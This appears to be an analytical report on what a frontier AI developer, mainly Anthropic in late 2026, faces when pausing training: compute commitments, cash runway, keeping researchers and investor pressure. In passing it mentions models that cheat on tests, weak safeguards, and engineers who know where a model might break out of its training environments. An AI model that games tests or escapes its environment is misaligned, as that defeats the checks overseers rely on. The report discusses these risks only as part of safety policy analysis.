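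Anthropic also leases chips. In one arrangement, a separate company buys Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use. Lenders led by funds of the investment firm Apollo have committed $34.5 billion to that company, to be released in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The chip company Broadcom backs the debt up to a fixed limit. According to Epoch AI, the lenders rely on a defined pool of payments, with the equipment as collateral. Anthropic's rent therefore goes toward repaying these lenders, which makes the rent hard to renegotiate during a pause.

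A company that runs short of computing capacity can rent more for a brief period, usually at a higher price. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026, when its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to additional short-term computing and to accounting expenses with no immediate effect on cash, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Rijo puts the cost of the short-term computing at $5 billion. A pausing company can drop these rentals sooner than its other capacity, by not renewing them.

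Anthropic's suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets for the preceding twelve months. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A pause could make the money from both companies harder for Anthropic to get.

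### The bill and when it falls due

In its 2 November filing, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments because those contracts have no fixed price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

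About $213.8 billion of the November total, nearly a quarter, is not firmly committed, because it belongs to agreements that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a site. But only $4.3 billion of that is due in the first twelve months, when Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion. If it paused at once and cancelled everything it could, it would still owe about 94% of that year's bill.

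Ending the SpaceXAI contracts offers the largest early saving. SpaceXAI, which also develops AI models, rents Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic has to wait for the initial periods to end before giving notice, it can leave one agreement in about April 2027 and the other in about June. Leaving would therefore save nothing during a six-week pause and little during a six-month one. In a year-long pause starting in December, leaving both would save more than $15 billion. However, Anthropic would lose the capacity permanently and might have to pay more to replace it.

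### The cash available

Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Mowshowitz gives a figure of $131 billion, which may include longer-term investments, out of $141 billion raised. By either figure, the company had spent little of its investors' money. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. It had an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter, but its adjusted operating income for that quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and some other charges, was $2.46 billion, so the loss does not mean the company has since begun to use up its cash quickly.

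Anthropic's share sale in November nearly doubled its cash. The widely reported total of $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*) covers only the initial sale, at $83 a share. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic and about $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more shares from the company. Anthropic (2026) put the final proceeds at $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. In total, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, which raises the lower of the two earlier balances to roughly $240 billion.

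### How long the cash lasts

Runway is the time a company can keep paying its bills from the money it has:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly payments − monthly receipts)

If receipts exceed payments, the company isn't using up its cash and the formula does not apply.

Anthropic's computing payments average $5.9 billion a month for the first year, according to the filed schedule. Its other costs can be estimated from the first half of 2026, when adjusted operating costs were about $14.7 billion, including $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026)). The remainder is a little under $1 billion a month. Raising this to $1.5 billion to allow for growth since then brings estimated total payments to $7.4 billion a month.

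The next table compares this with three levels of revenue: the October run rate, the third-quarter average and half the third-quarter average. The last is worse than any case in the earlier revenue estimates. The table treats revenue as cash received and excludes interest on the cash balance.

| Monthly receipts | Monthly shortfall | Cash used in six weeks | In six months | In a year | Runway from $240 billion |
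|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | Over 28 years |
| $5.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | About 12 years |
| $2.8 billion | $4.6 billion | $6.3 billion | $28 billion | $55 billion | About 4 years |

Anthropic could pay for a pause of any of these lengths. If its revenue halved on the first day and stayed at that level for a year, the company would still have about $185 billion. It is unclear how much of the SpaceXAI rent the filed schedule includes. If the schedule includes none of it, the year would use about $92 billion, well under half the company's cash.

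The last column overstates the runways because the payments rise. After September 2027, the filed commitments average about $9.8 billion a month until the end of 2030. If Anthropic's revenue never grew beyond its third-quarter level, the cash would run out around the end of 2030, after about four years instead of twelve. A company should calculate its runway month by month from the contracts and use the simple formula only for short periods.

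The same increase in payments explains why growth plans limit a pause before cash does. To cover $9.8 billion of computing and $1.5 billion of other costs each month, Anthropic needs revenue of about $34 billion a quarter, twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company told investors in its prospectus that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue.

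If a year-long pause held revenue at $17 billion a quarter until autumn 2027, and revenue then grew by 10% a quarter, receipts would catch up with payments in the third quarter of 2029, based on the averages above. Anthropic would have used about $77 billion by then, roughly a third of its cash. It would survive, but with much less money for capacity it has not yet ordered, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more capacity than it has already committed to buy. A longer pause, or weaker growth afterward, would force it to raise new money or shrink its plans.

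Outside funding might also become harder to get, though slowly. Google can defer the funding it has tied to revenue targets. But Anthropic's twelve-month revenue would keep rising until mid-2027 even if quarterly revenue stopped growing now, because the weak quarters of early 2026 would drop out of the total. A pause of six weeks or six months is therefore unlikely to make Anthropic miss the targets unless they rise steeply. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also places the danger in the next couple of years, when Anthropic could struggle to pay for computing capacity if demand for its products nears saturation.

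### Companies with less cash, or a rich parent

Anthropic's strong position is recent. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A developer in that situation depends on its next funding round, and may run out of money in months instead of years if a pause frightens off investors.

OpenAI is somewhere in between. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $3.3 billion a month. If its payments matched those assumed for Anthropic, the shortfall would be about $4.1 billion a month, and the full $122 billion would last two and a half years. The money could run out much sooner. OpenAI has had other cash to draw on, but it has also been spending since March, and in November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though that total may have changed a good deal since.

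Runway matters little for a developer inside a large, profitable group. Williams notes that at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash than Anthropic. Google can pay for idle chips out of its advertising profits, and its cloud business can rent them to other companies, including Anthropic. The limit on a pause at Google is how much its parent company is willing to spend on AI without a return. The cost of AI is significant even for rich groups. In October, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a share offering to finance AI, according to Radar Digital.

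### What to do with unused capacity

The company pays for its computers whether or not it pauses, so putting them to another use costs little extra. Anthropic's computing bill for six weeks is about $8.1 billion. If the delayed pretraining run would have taken a third of the capacity, the company has to find another use for about $2.7 billion worth of computing.

The most profitable use of the idle machines is serving customers. Anthropic could move customer requests onto them and let short-term rentals lapse, which would reduce the cost that pushed it into an operating loss. It would not need a supplier's permission to make this switch unless the contract restricts the capacity to training. But its software would have to work on the idle chips, and Anthropic uses several kinds. In a broad pause, demand would be the bigger constraint. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion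 in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of all computing and infrastructure spending. If those figures are comparable, a halt to all capabilities research could free more capacity than customers now use, and customers could not absorb it quickly without new models or much lower prices.

Safety research, such as stress tests, evaluations and monitoring, can use some of the remaining computing capacity. This work brings in no revenue, so it helps the company's runway only where it replaces spending the company would have made anyway. It also needs researchers to design the experiments, and some of the most useful experiments involve training large models, which the pause may forbid.

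Subletting computing capacity would bring in cash during a pause. SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic shows that a model developer can rent out a large amount of capacity, even to a rival. But SpaceXAI controls the computers it rents out, while a company that rents its computers, as Anthropic does in this deal, would usually need its supplier's consent to sublet them. Finding a tenant, agreeing terms and moving the company's data and model weights off the machines could easily take longer than six weeks. The tenants most able to use the capacity are other frontier developers, so subletting could speed up the companies that the pausing company is worried about.

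Deferring payments keeps cash in the company but raises the eventual bill. Under one agreement, Anthropic can pay chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom instead of cash, at 9% compounding interest (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the interest compounds yearly, $10 billion deferred for three years becomes about $13 billion. The notes don't cover the cloud minimums. With $240 billion in hand, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% for a short pause, but a company with less cash might find such an arrangement valuable. Asking suppliers to deliver new capacity later would also defer payments, but it could delay Amazon's financing, which depends on capacity milestones.

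### Contract terms to ask for in advance

A company has the most bargaining power before it signs, when suppliers are competing for the order. For a short pause, the most useful term is a minimum spend that the company can meet over several years, because it can then use less during the pause and make up the spending later. Under a monthly or quarterly minimum, it would have to pay for capacity it didn't use. Zinner gives multi-year totals for the Google and Amazon contracts and says Anthropic must pay any shortfall, but doesn't say how often the suppliers check for one.

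For a longer pause, the company needs a right to postpone delivery of new capacity for a fee fixed in the contract. It should also stagger the end dates of its contracts, so that some capacity comes up for renewal every few months. A right to cancel on 90 days' notice is more powerful, but the SpaceXAI agreements also give this right to the supplier, which could withdraw the computers while customers depend on them. The company could ask for the supplier to give longer notice.

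The right to sublet capacity is worth negotiating even if the company never expects to use it. The supplier's consent would be required but could not be "unreasonably withheld", a standard phrase in commercial leases. The company should also secure the right to move its spending between kinds of chip and between training and serving customers. If the supplier is also a lender, the contract should freeze revenue and capacity targets during a declared safety pause. Suppliers will charge for all of this, and their own lenders may refuse some of it. To decide what to pay, a company can compare the price of these terms with the cost of the capacity that would otherwise sit idle. For Anthropic, that cost is about $2 billion for each month of delayed pretraining, using the one-third assumption above.

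## Keeping researchers

A company can enforce its supply contracts during a pause, but its researchers are free to leave. In California, where most frontier developers are based, a researcher can resign and start at a rival the next day. Any pause will displease some staff, since capabilities researchers lose much of their usual work when training stops. Safety researchers, however, gain time and computing power, and some of them leave companies that refuse to slow down.

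### What capabilities researchers lose

When a company delays a pretraining run, the people who designed it can still test ideas on small models, but they cannot find out whether those ideas work at full scale. They also lose credit, because a researcher's reputation depends largely on the models they helped to build, and a rival may release the same idea first.

A pause can also reduce researchers' pay, because much of it comes as shares that they earn, or vest, over several years. Someone with $10 million of unvested shares loses $3 million if the price falls by 30%, while a rival's offer comes at full value. Researchers are used to waiting months for a training run, so a six-week pause matters little to them, but a year without a restart date gives them a reason to reply to recruiters.

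Researchers who leave take knowledge that the company often never wrote down, such as which experiments failed, which data mixtures helped, and how to rescue an unstable training run. Trade-secret law forbids them to take files, but they remember what they learned. The company then restarts more slowly, and a rival that hires them can skip experiments the company has already run. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. That makes routine engineering easier to replace, but it probably increases the value of good judgement about which experiments to run.

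The best-known researcher to leave over a held-back product is Noam Shazeer, who helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google was slow to turn it into a product. He is also thought to have written an anonymous memo that called Google too bureaucratic and risk-averse to beat nimbler rivals. Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel de Freitas, founded the chatbot company Character.ai. Google brought both back in 2024 in a deal that licensed Character.ai's technology for a reported $2.7 billion (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*).

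The $2.7 billion also paid for the licence, so it overstates what Google paid for one researcher. Google's caution had no stated conditions or end date, and Shazeer had no reason to expect an end date. The case is therefore better evidence about an open-ended release hold than about a delay of a few weeks.

In June 2026 Shazeer, by then a vice president who co-led Google's Gemini models, left Google again, this time for OpenAI (eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026)). Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google was not pausing, but Kahn notes that its models had lost the top places on the leaderboards and that it was releasing them more slowly than its rivals. A long pause would put a company in the same position. Jumper may have had other motives,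 since Kahn also senses that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind.

### What rivals will pay

Meta's recruiting in 2025 shows how high offers can go. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that Meta offered such sums for only a few senior posts, and that they were not simply signing bonuses. One young researcher, Matt Deitke, reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its new AI laboratory.

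The companies Meta was recruiting from responded differently. OpenAI gave special bonuses to roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers that August, reportedly worth from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million each. Amodei refused to match individual offers because he thought it unfair to pay one person far more than an equally good colleague whom Meta had not approached. Pay was not always decisive, since two researchers who had left OpenAI for Meta returned within weeks.

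In 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, published the most useful comparison of retention. It measured the share of recruits still at their company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one. These figures cover people hired by 2023, when Anthropic was small, and a period without training pauses.

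The evidence for 2026 is mostly reports of well-known researchers changing jobs. Besides Jumper, Anthropic recruited two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on 27 July that she was leaving because she was exhausted, and two days later news broke that she would lead OpenAI's research on using AI to improve AI. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, collects these moves. Such lists leave out everyone who stayed, so they cannot replace a retention rate. They do suggest that star researchers move to whichever companies are ahead, and a company that pauses risks losing its lead.

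### Why safety researchers leave

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became OpenAI's strongest competitor. They had left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts also played a part (Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

More safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned that May, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks. By August, about half of the staff who worked on long-term AI risk had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague.

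Anthropic has since had resignations too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, left in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. In September Jacob Coxon quit, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

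Coxon had worked at the two companies for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors. But he feared that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A credible pause might therefore have addressed his concern better than a larger share grant. He kept his OpenAI shares, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice for him than for someone with no other stake in the industry.

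Safety researchers who leave know how a model cheats on tests, which safeguards are weak and how close past incidents came to causing serious harm. A rival gains less commercially from this knowledge than from a training recipe, and the public benefits if the rival uses it to make its own models safer. But the pausing company has fewer people left who can judge whether it has met its conditions for restarting, which can make the pause longer.

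It is hard to measure how many employees feel as Coxon did. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many staff no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

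People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff, even when a story has two dozen sources, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Staff can also doubt that a model should be released without supporting a training pause. Some insiders would rather keep frontier models for internal use, which would let capabilities research continue.

The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are a firmer count. The signers include leaders of capabilities research, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta hired from OpenAI during its 2025 campaign. The two groups of researchers therefore share more views than their job titles suggest.

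But the statement does not ask any company to pause alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, commented, "This works only if it is done internationally". Signing was also safe for most employees, because Amodei signed too and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to supporting voluntary action when he wrote that he would like companies to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government gets involved.

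Senior researchers have influence because they are scarce. According to *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), any deal that the companies strike with Washington or one another will also have to satisfy their top scientists. So will any decision to start or end a pause. Researchers can also act together, as when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023.

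### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, shows what can happen to a workforce when a technology company stops for safety reasons and cannot restart. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, and the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Two days later Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in every other city.

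Cruise's shares did not trade on an exchange, but a regular programme let employees sell some of theirs. In mid-November the company cancelled that quarter's sale. US employees generally owe income tax when their stock units vest and become shares, so a cancelled sale can leave them with a tax bill and no cash from the shares to pay it. Staff complained, and within days Cruise promised them another chance to sell, but the company's next internal valuation was $11.80 a share, down from $24.27 a quarter earlier.

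Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 19 November, and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned the next day. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, 24% of its workforce. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

Cruise put some cars back on the road in 2024 with human drivers, but it never resumed its driverless service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. In February 2025 GM laid off about half of Cruise's remaining staff and moved most of the others to work on driver assistance in its own cars.

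Much of this does not carry over to a frontier AI company. Cruise lost its entire service, while an AI company that pauses training keeps selling its existing models. A regulator had suspended Cruise in its home market after an injury, and Cruise could not lift the suspension itself. It depended on one parent company, GM, for money, and GM was losing patience with a business that had little revenue. GM and Cruise also decided on the job cuts themselves, so it is impossible to tell how many researchers would have left by choice.

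Cruise's experience with its share sale does carry over, at least to a private company such as OpenAI. Cruise cancelled the sale when employees had most reason to doubt their shares, which turned a worry about the future into an immediate loss. Reinstating the sale could not undo that loss. A company planning to pause should decide beforehand whether scheduled sales will go ahead and how it will set the price.

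### Moving staff to safety work

The cheapest way to keep capabilities researchers is to give them worthwhile work. By November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them (Nolan). If "dozens" means about 50, the two groups make up about 3% of Anthropic's workforce of more than 5,000, but a far larger share of the people who build its models.

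The transfers add little to the wage bill, because the company already employs these people. They do slow capabilities research, and the slowdown continues after the pause if the people transferred don't go back. Anthropic described the first group's move as indefinite. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, counted the transfers as a sacrifice separate from the delay itself.

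Some skills transfer well. Engineers who built training environments know where a model might break out of them, and someone who ran a pretraining cluster knows who can access the weights. Transfers fail when the new work seems meant only to occupy people until the pause ends. Safety teams may not have enough experienced people to supervise more than 100 newcomers, and a star pretraining researcher may see a security task as a demotion. The company can reduce that risk by counting safety work fully toward promotion and telling each person whether their old job will still be there.

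### Shares, sales and retention pay

A company can grant new shares to make up for a fall in the value of old ones. To restore the $3 million lost in the earlier example, it would grant $3 million of new shares, vesting over perhaps two years. This leaves each existing shareholder with a slightly smaller part of the company. The grant falls short if the share price keeps falling and overpays if the price recovers. It also wouldn't help keep someone like Coxon, who was willing to give up shares altogether.

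In a tender offer, the company or outside investors buy shares from employees at a set price. OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. A sale during a pause shows employees that their shares are still worth something. If investors buy the shares, the company spends little cash, but the investors may offer a low price or withdraw. A researcher who has just collected several million dollars can also more easily afford to leave.

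Employees of a listed company can sell their shares on the stock exchange, so the company does not need tender offers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentioned this benefit when Anthropic first filed. New listings usually come with a lock-up, a period in which employees may not sell, so if a pause comes soon after a listing, they may be unable to sell as the price falls.

Retention pay is a bonus for staying until a given date. If the company pays it when training restarts, researchers have a financial reason to press for an early restart. If it pays them for every month the pause lasts, they gain from a longer pause. Paying the bonus on a fixed calendar date avoids both problems. The same terms should apply to the safety staff who advise on the restart, since their advice is less trustworthy if their own pay depends on it.

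Since January 2026, California has banned most contracts that make workers repay money to their employer if they leave. Some signing bonuses are exempt, but an employer that pays a retention bonus in advance and demands it back from those who leave is taking a legal risk. Paying the bonus after the employee has stayed is safer. A company also should not make the money conditional on silence about safety. In 2024, OpenAI had to drop exit agreements that threatened former staff with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company.

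Selective bonuses would also be a departure for Anthropic, which makes job candidates a standard offer and doesn't negotiate, according to *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026). A secret list of who gets paid extra to stay rarely remains secret, and employees left off it learn that the company is less concerned about keeping them.

### Garden leave and non-compete agreements

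Garden leave only delays a departure. The company keeps paying someone who has resigned, and during that time they may not work for a competitor, so what they know goes out of date. Six months of leave for ten people who each earn $3 million a year costs $15 million.

Whether this works depends on local law. California voids almost every contract that stops a person from working in their profession, and since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states. A California employer can offer a paid notice period, during which the employee still owes it loyalty. But the employee can usually give up the pay and leave at once, and a contract that forbids this may be void as a disguised non-compete.

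British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some researchers out of competing jobs for six months, and senior ones for up to a year, on full pay. In late 2025 the British government published options for limiting or banning such clauses, so a company should check the current rules before relying on a non-compete.

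A year is a long time in AI research, and people who expect to lose one to garden leave may never join. Garden leave can also push a hesitant employee out early. Someone who expects a long pause and would have to wait six months before starting elsewhere has a reason to resign on the first day of the pause.

### Candour about the restart

Telling researchers what has to happen before training resumes takes little effort. A useful briefing would state the conditions, who decides whether they have been met, when the next review is, and what will happen to each team's project. OpenAI's staff had no restart date in August 2026, but they could see from the company's requirements for resuming which work would bring the restart closer.

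Candour won't help keep researchers if the company promises a date for ending the pause and then misses it. The company can more safely promise a date for its next decision, as Anthropic in effect did for January.

At a listed company, the restart date might move the share price, in which case employees who know it cannot legally trade on it until it is public. If the company briefs 1,000 people in confidence, it may have to stop all of them from selling shares, which removes one of their reasons to stay. Publishing the conditions and the review date avoids this, but rivals then also learn how long they have before the company might restart.

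### A retention package for 200 researchers

Suppose a company with Anthropic's finances starts a six-month pause and wants to keep 200 key capabilities and safety researchers. It offers each $2 million on top of normal pay. Half is cash, paid to everyone who is still there after six months. The other half is shares that vest after twelve months, so staff have a reason to stay through the restart. The face value of the package is $400 million.

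If 40 of the 200 would leave within the year without the package and 20 would leave with it, the package prevents 20 departures. If four fifths of those who leave do so in the first six months and the share price does not change, the company pays cash to 184 people and shares to 180, a total of $364 million. US payroll tax of 1.45% brings the cost to about $369 million, or about $18 million per departure prevented.

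The result depends mostly on how many people the offer persuades, which the company can only guess:

| Researchers who leave despite the package | Departures prevented | Total cost | Cost per departure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | $351 million | $35 million |
| 20 | 20 | $369 million | $18 million |
| 10 | 30 | $388 million | $13 million |

Most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. In the middle case, they are 160 of the 180 people who collect the full award. Paying only those likely to leave would cost less, but the company cannot reliably identify them, and the policy would reward anyone who threatens to leave.

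$18 million is well below the largest sums Meta offered in 2025, and it is probably cheap for keeping someone who would take a year's worth of unpublished training methods to a rival. But a list of 200 people is likely to also include capable engineers whom the company could replace in three months, and for them it is far too much.

Anthropic could easily afford the package, which would cost about two days of its scheduled computing payments, or 0.15% of its cash. But $2 million will not keep a researcher who has a $100 million offer. Matching ten such offers would cost $1 billion, nearly three times the cost of the whole package. The company has to accept that it may lose a few of its most famous people, and it has to make sure that others know how to do their work.

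The shares are the weak part of the design. If the share price halves during the pause, the second half of the award falls to $500,000 just as rivals' offers become more tempting. Paying the whole award in cash removes that risk for about the same money. If the pause runs past six months, the company also needs a second award, because the first will have been paid before the restart.

### Do responsible practices attract recruits?

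Amodei argues that caution helps a company hire. In his November essay, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a pause should attract some researchers while driving others away.

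Safety or mission seems to have drawn some researchers to Anthropic. The State of AI, citing Coxon's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he joined for the company's safety reputation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he moved there for the chance to help design Claude's character and to help the world through the transition to advanced AI, though he was not confident that Anthropic was the best place to do so. Leike left OpenAI over safety and chose Anthropic. SignalFire's retention figures are consistent with these cases.

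Each of the four pieces of evidence has a limit or another possible explanation. Anthropic was also growing very fast, and its shares were making early employees rich, which would attract and keep people even at a company with no reputation for safety. According to Mills, Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected no financial return. Coxon left after four months, so a reputation for safety can attract people who will resign if they think the company falls short of it.

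Anthropic tries to select for commitment. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. A poster on the workplace forum Blind said they had told the interviewer they would not be happy with worthless stock, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Applicants with strong views about money can prepare an answer, particularly with a paid coach.

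The claim is most convincing for safety researchers, who have said publicly why they came and sometimes why they left. There is little evidence that it holds for capabilities researchers. Jumper and Karpathy joined before Anthropic's training pauses, when the company was gaining on its rivals, so their moves do not show whether they would have joined a company that had paused training.

The delay announced on 30 November provides a better test. Anthropic could compare acceptance rates before and after that date among candidates who held competing offers, separately for capabilities and safety jobs. It would need several months of data and would have to allow for changes in its share price over the same period. It should also ask the people who turned it down about their decision, since Amodei's account rests on those who accepted.

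## Answering to investors and shareholders

Most shareholders in frontier companies invested because they expected fast growth, and Amodei has said that trillions of dollars of capital oppose slowing down. Shareholders can rarely order a company to restart training, but they can make a pause more expensive. They have the most power over a company that still needs their money.

### How investors can press for a restart

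Investors can refuse to fund the next round, or fund it only at a lower price. If a company worth $600 billion sells $30 billion of new shares, the buyers receive just under 5% of the company. If a pause has halved its value, the buyers receive 9% for the same $30 billion, and existing shareholders, including staff, are left with a smaller part.

Investors can also attach conditions to their money. In 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, which would have shrunk to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, but an investor could also make funding depend on the start of a training run.

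When shareholders sell on a stock exchange, the company loses no cash, because another investor pays for the shares. But if the selling lowers the share price, staff pay loses value and the company's next share sale raises less. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index must hold its shares whatever they think of a pause. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) bases the $6 billion figure on market estimates.

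Shareholders can lobby directors privately or campaign in public. At Anthropic they can only persuade, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes and a trust elects most of the board. Persuasion sometimes works, even on a board that investors can't vote on. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors pressed its nonprofit board to bring back Altman after it dismissed him. Nearly all the staff also threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

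Contract rights can be quicker to use than any of these. Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares, which let them veto steps such as issuing more shares or selling the company. These vetoes usually end when the company goes public. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, has also expressly allowed companies since August 2024 to give a shareholder a contractual veto over board decisions. An investor who enforces a contract does not have to prove that the directors did anything wrong.

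| Type of company | Investors' strongest lever | What protects a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Private, needs another funding round | Refusing money or attaching conditions to it | Raising enough cash before the pause |
| Listed, with plenty of cash | Driving down the share price, then suing | Founders' or trustees' votes, and clear warnings to buyers |
| Unit inside a larger group | The parent cuts the budget or replaces the managers | The parent's profits and its patience |

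A lab wholly owned by a parent company has only one shareholder to convince, but the parent can overrule it at any time. The parent also has its own shareholders, who follow the race between models. Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 7.35% on 30 November after the bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). A long pause at Google DeepMind would put such gains at risk.

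Until November 2026, Anthropic was itself a private company preparing to raise money. In September, Reuters reported that the company was considering releasing a model before its share offering to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before trading began. That fits the report but does not show that the offering determined the date or that any investor asked for the release. The report is still a reason to expect that a company will find it hardest to hold back a model in the months before it sells shares. Amodei announced the training delay after Anthropic had received the money from the offering.

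### The share price after Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's shares were swinging widely before anyone outside the company had read about the November delay. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, above the offer price of $83. They closed that day just over $97, while US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 13% in the next session (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's digest of press reports, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

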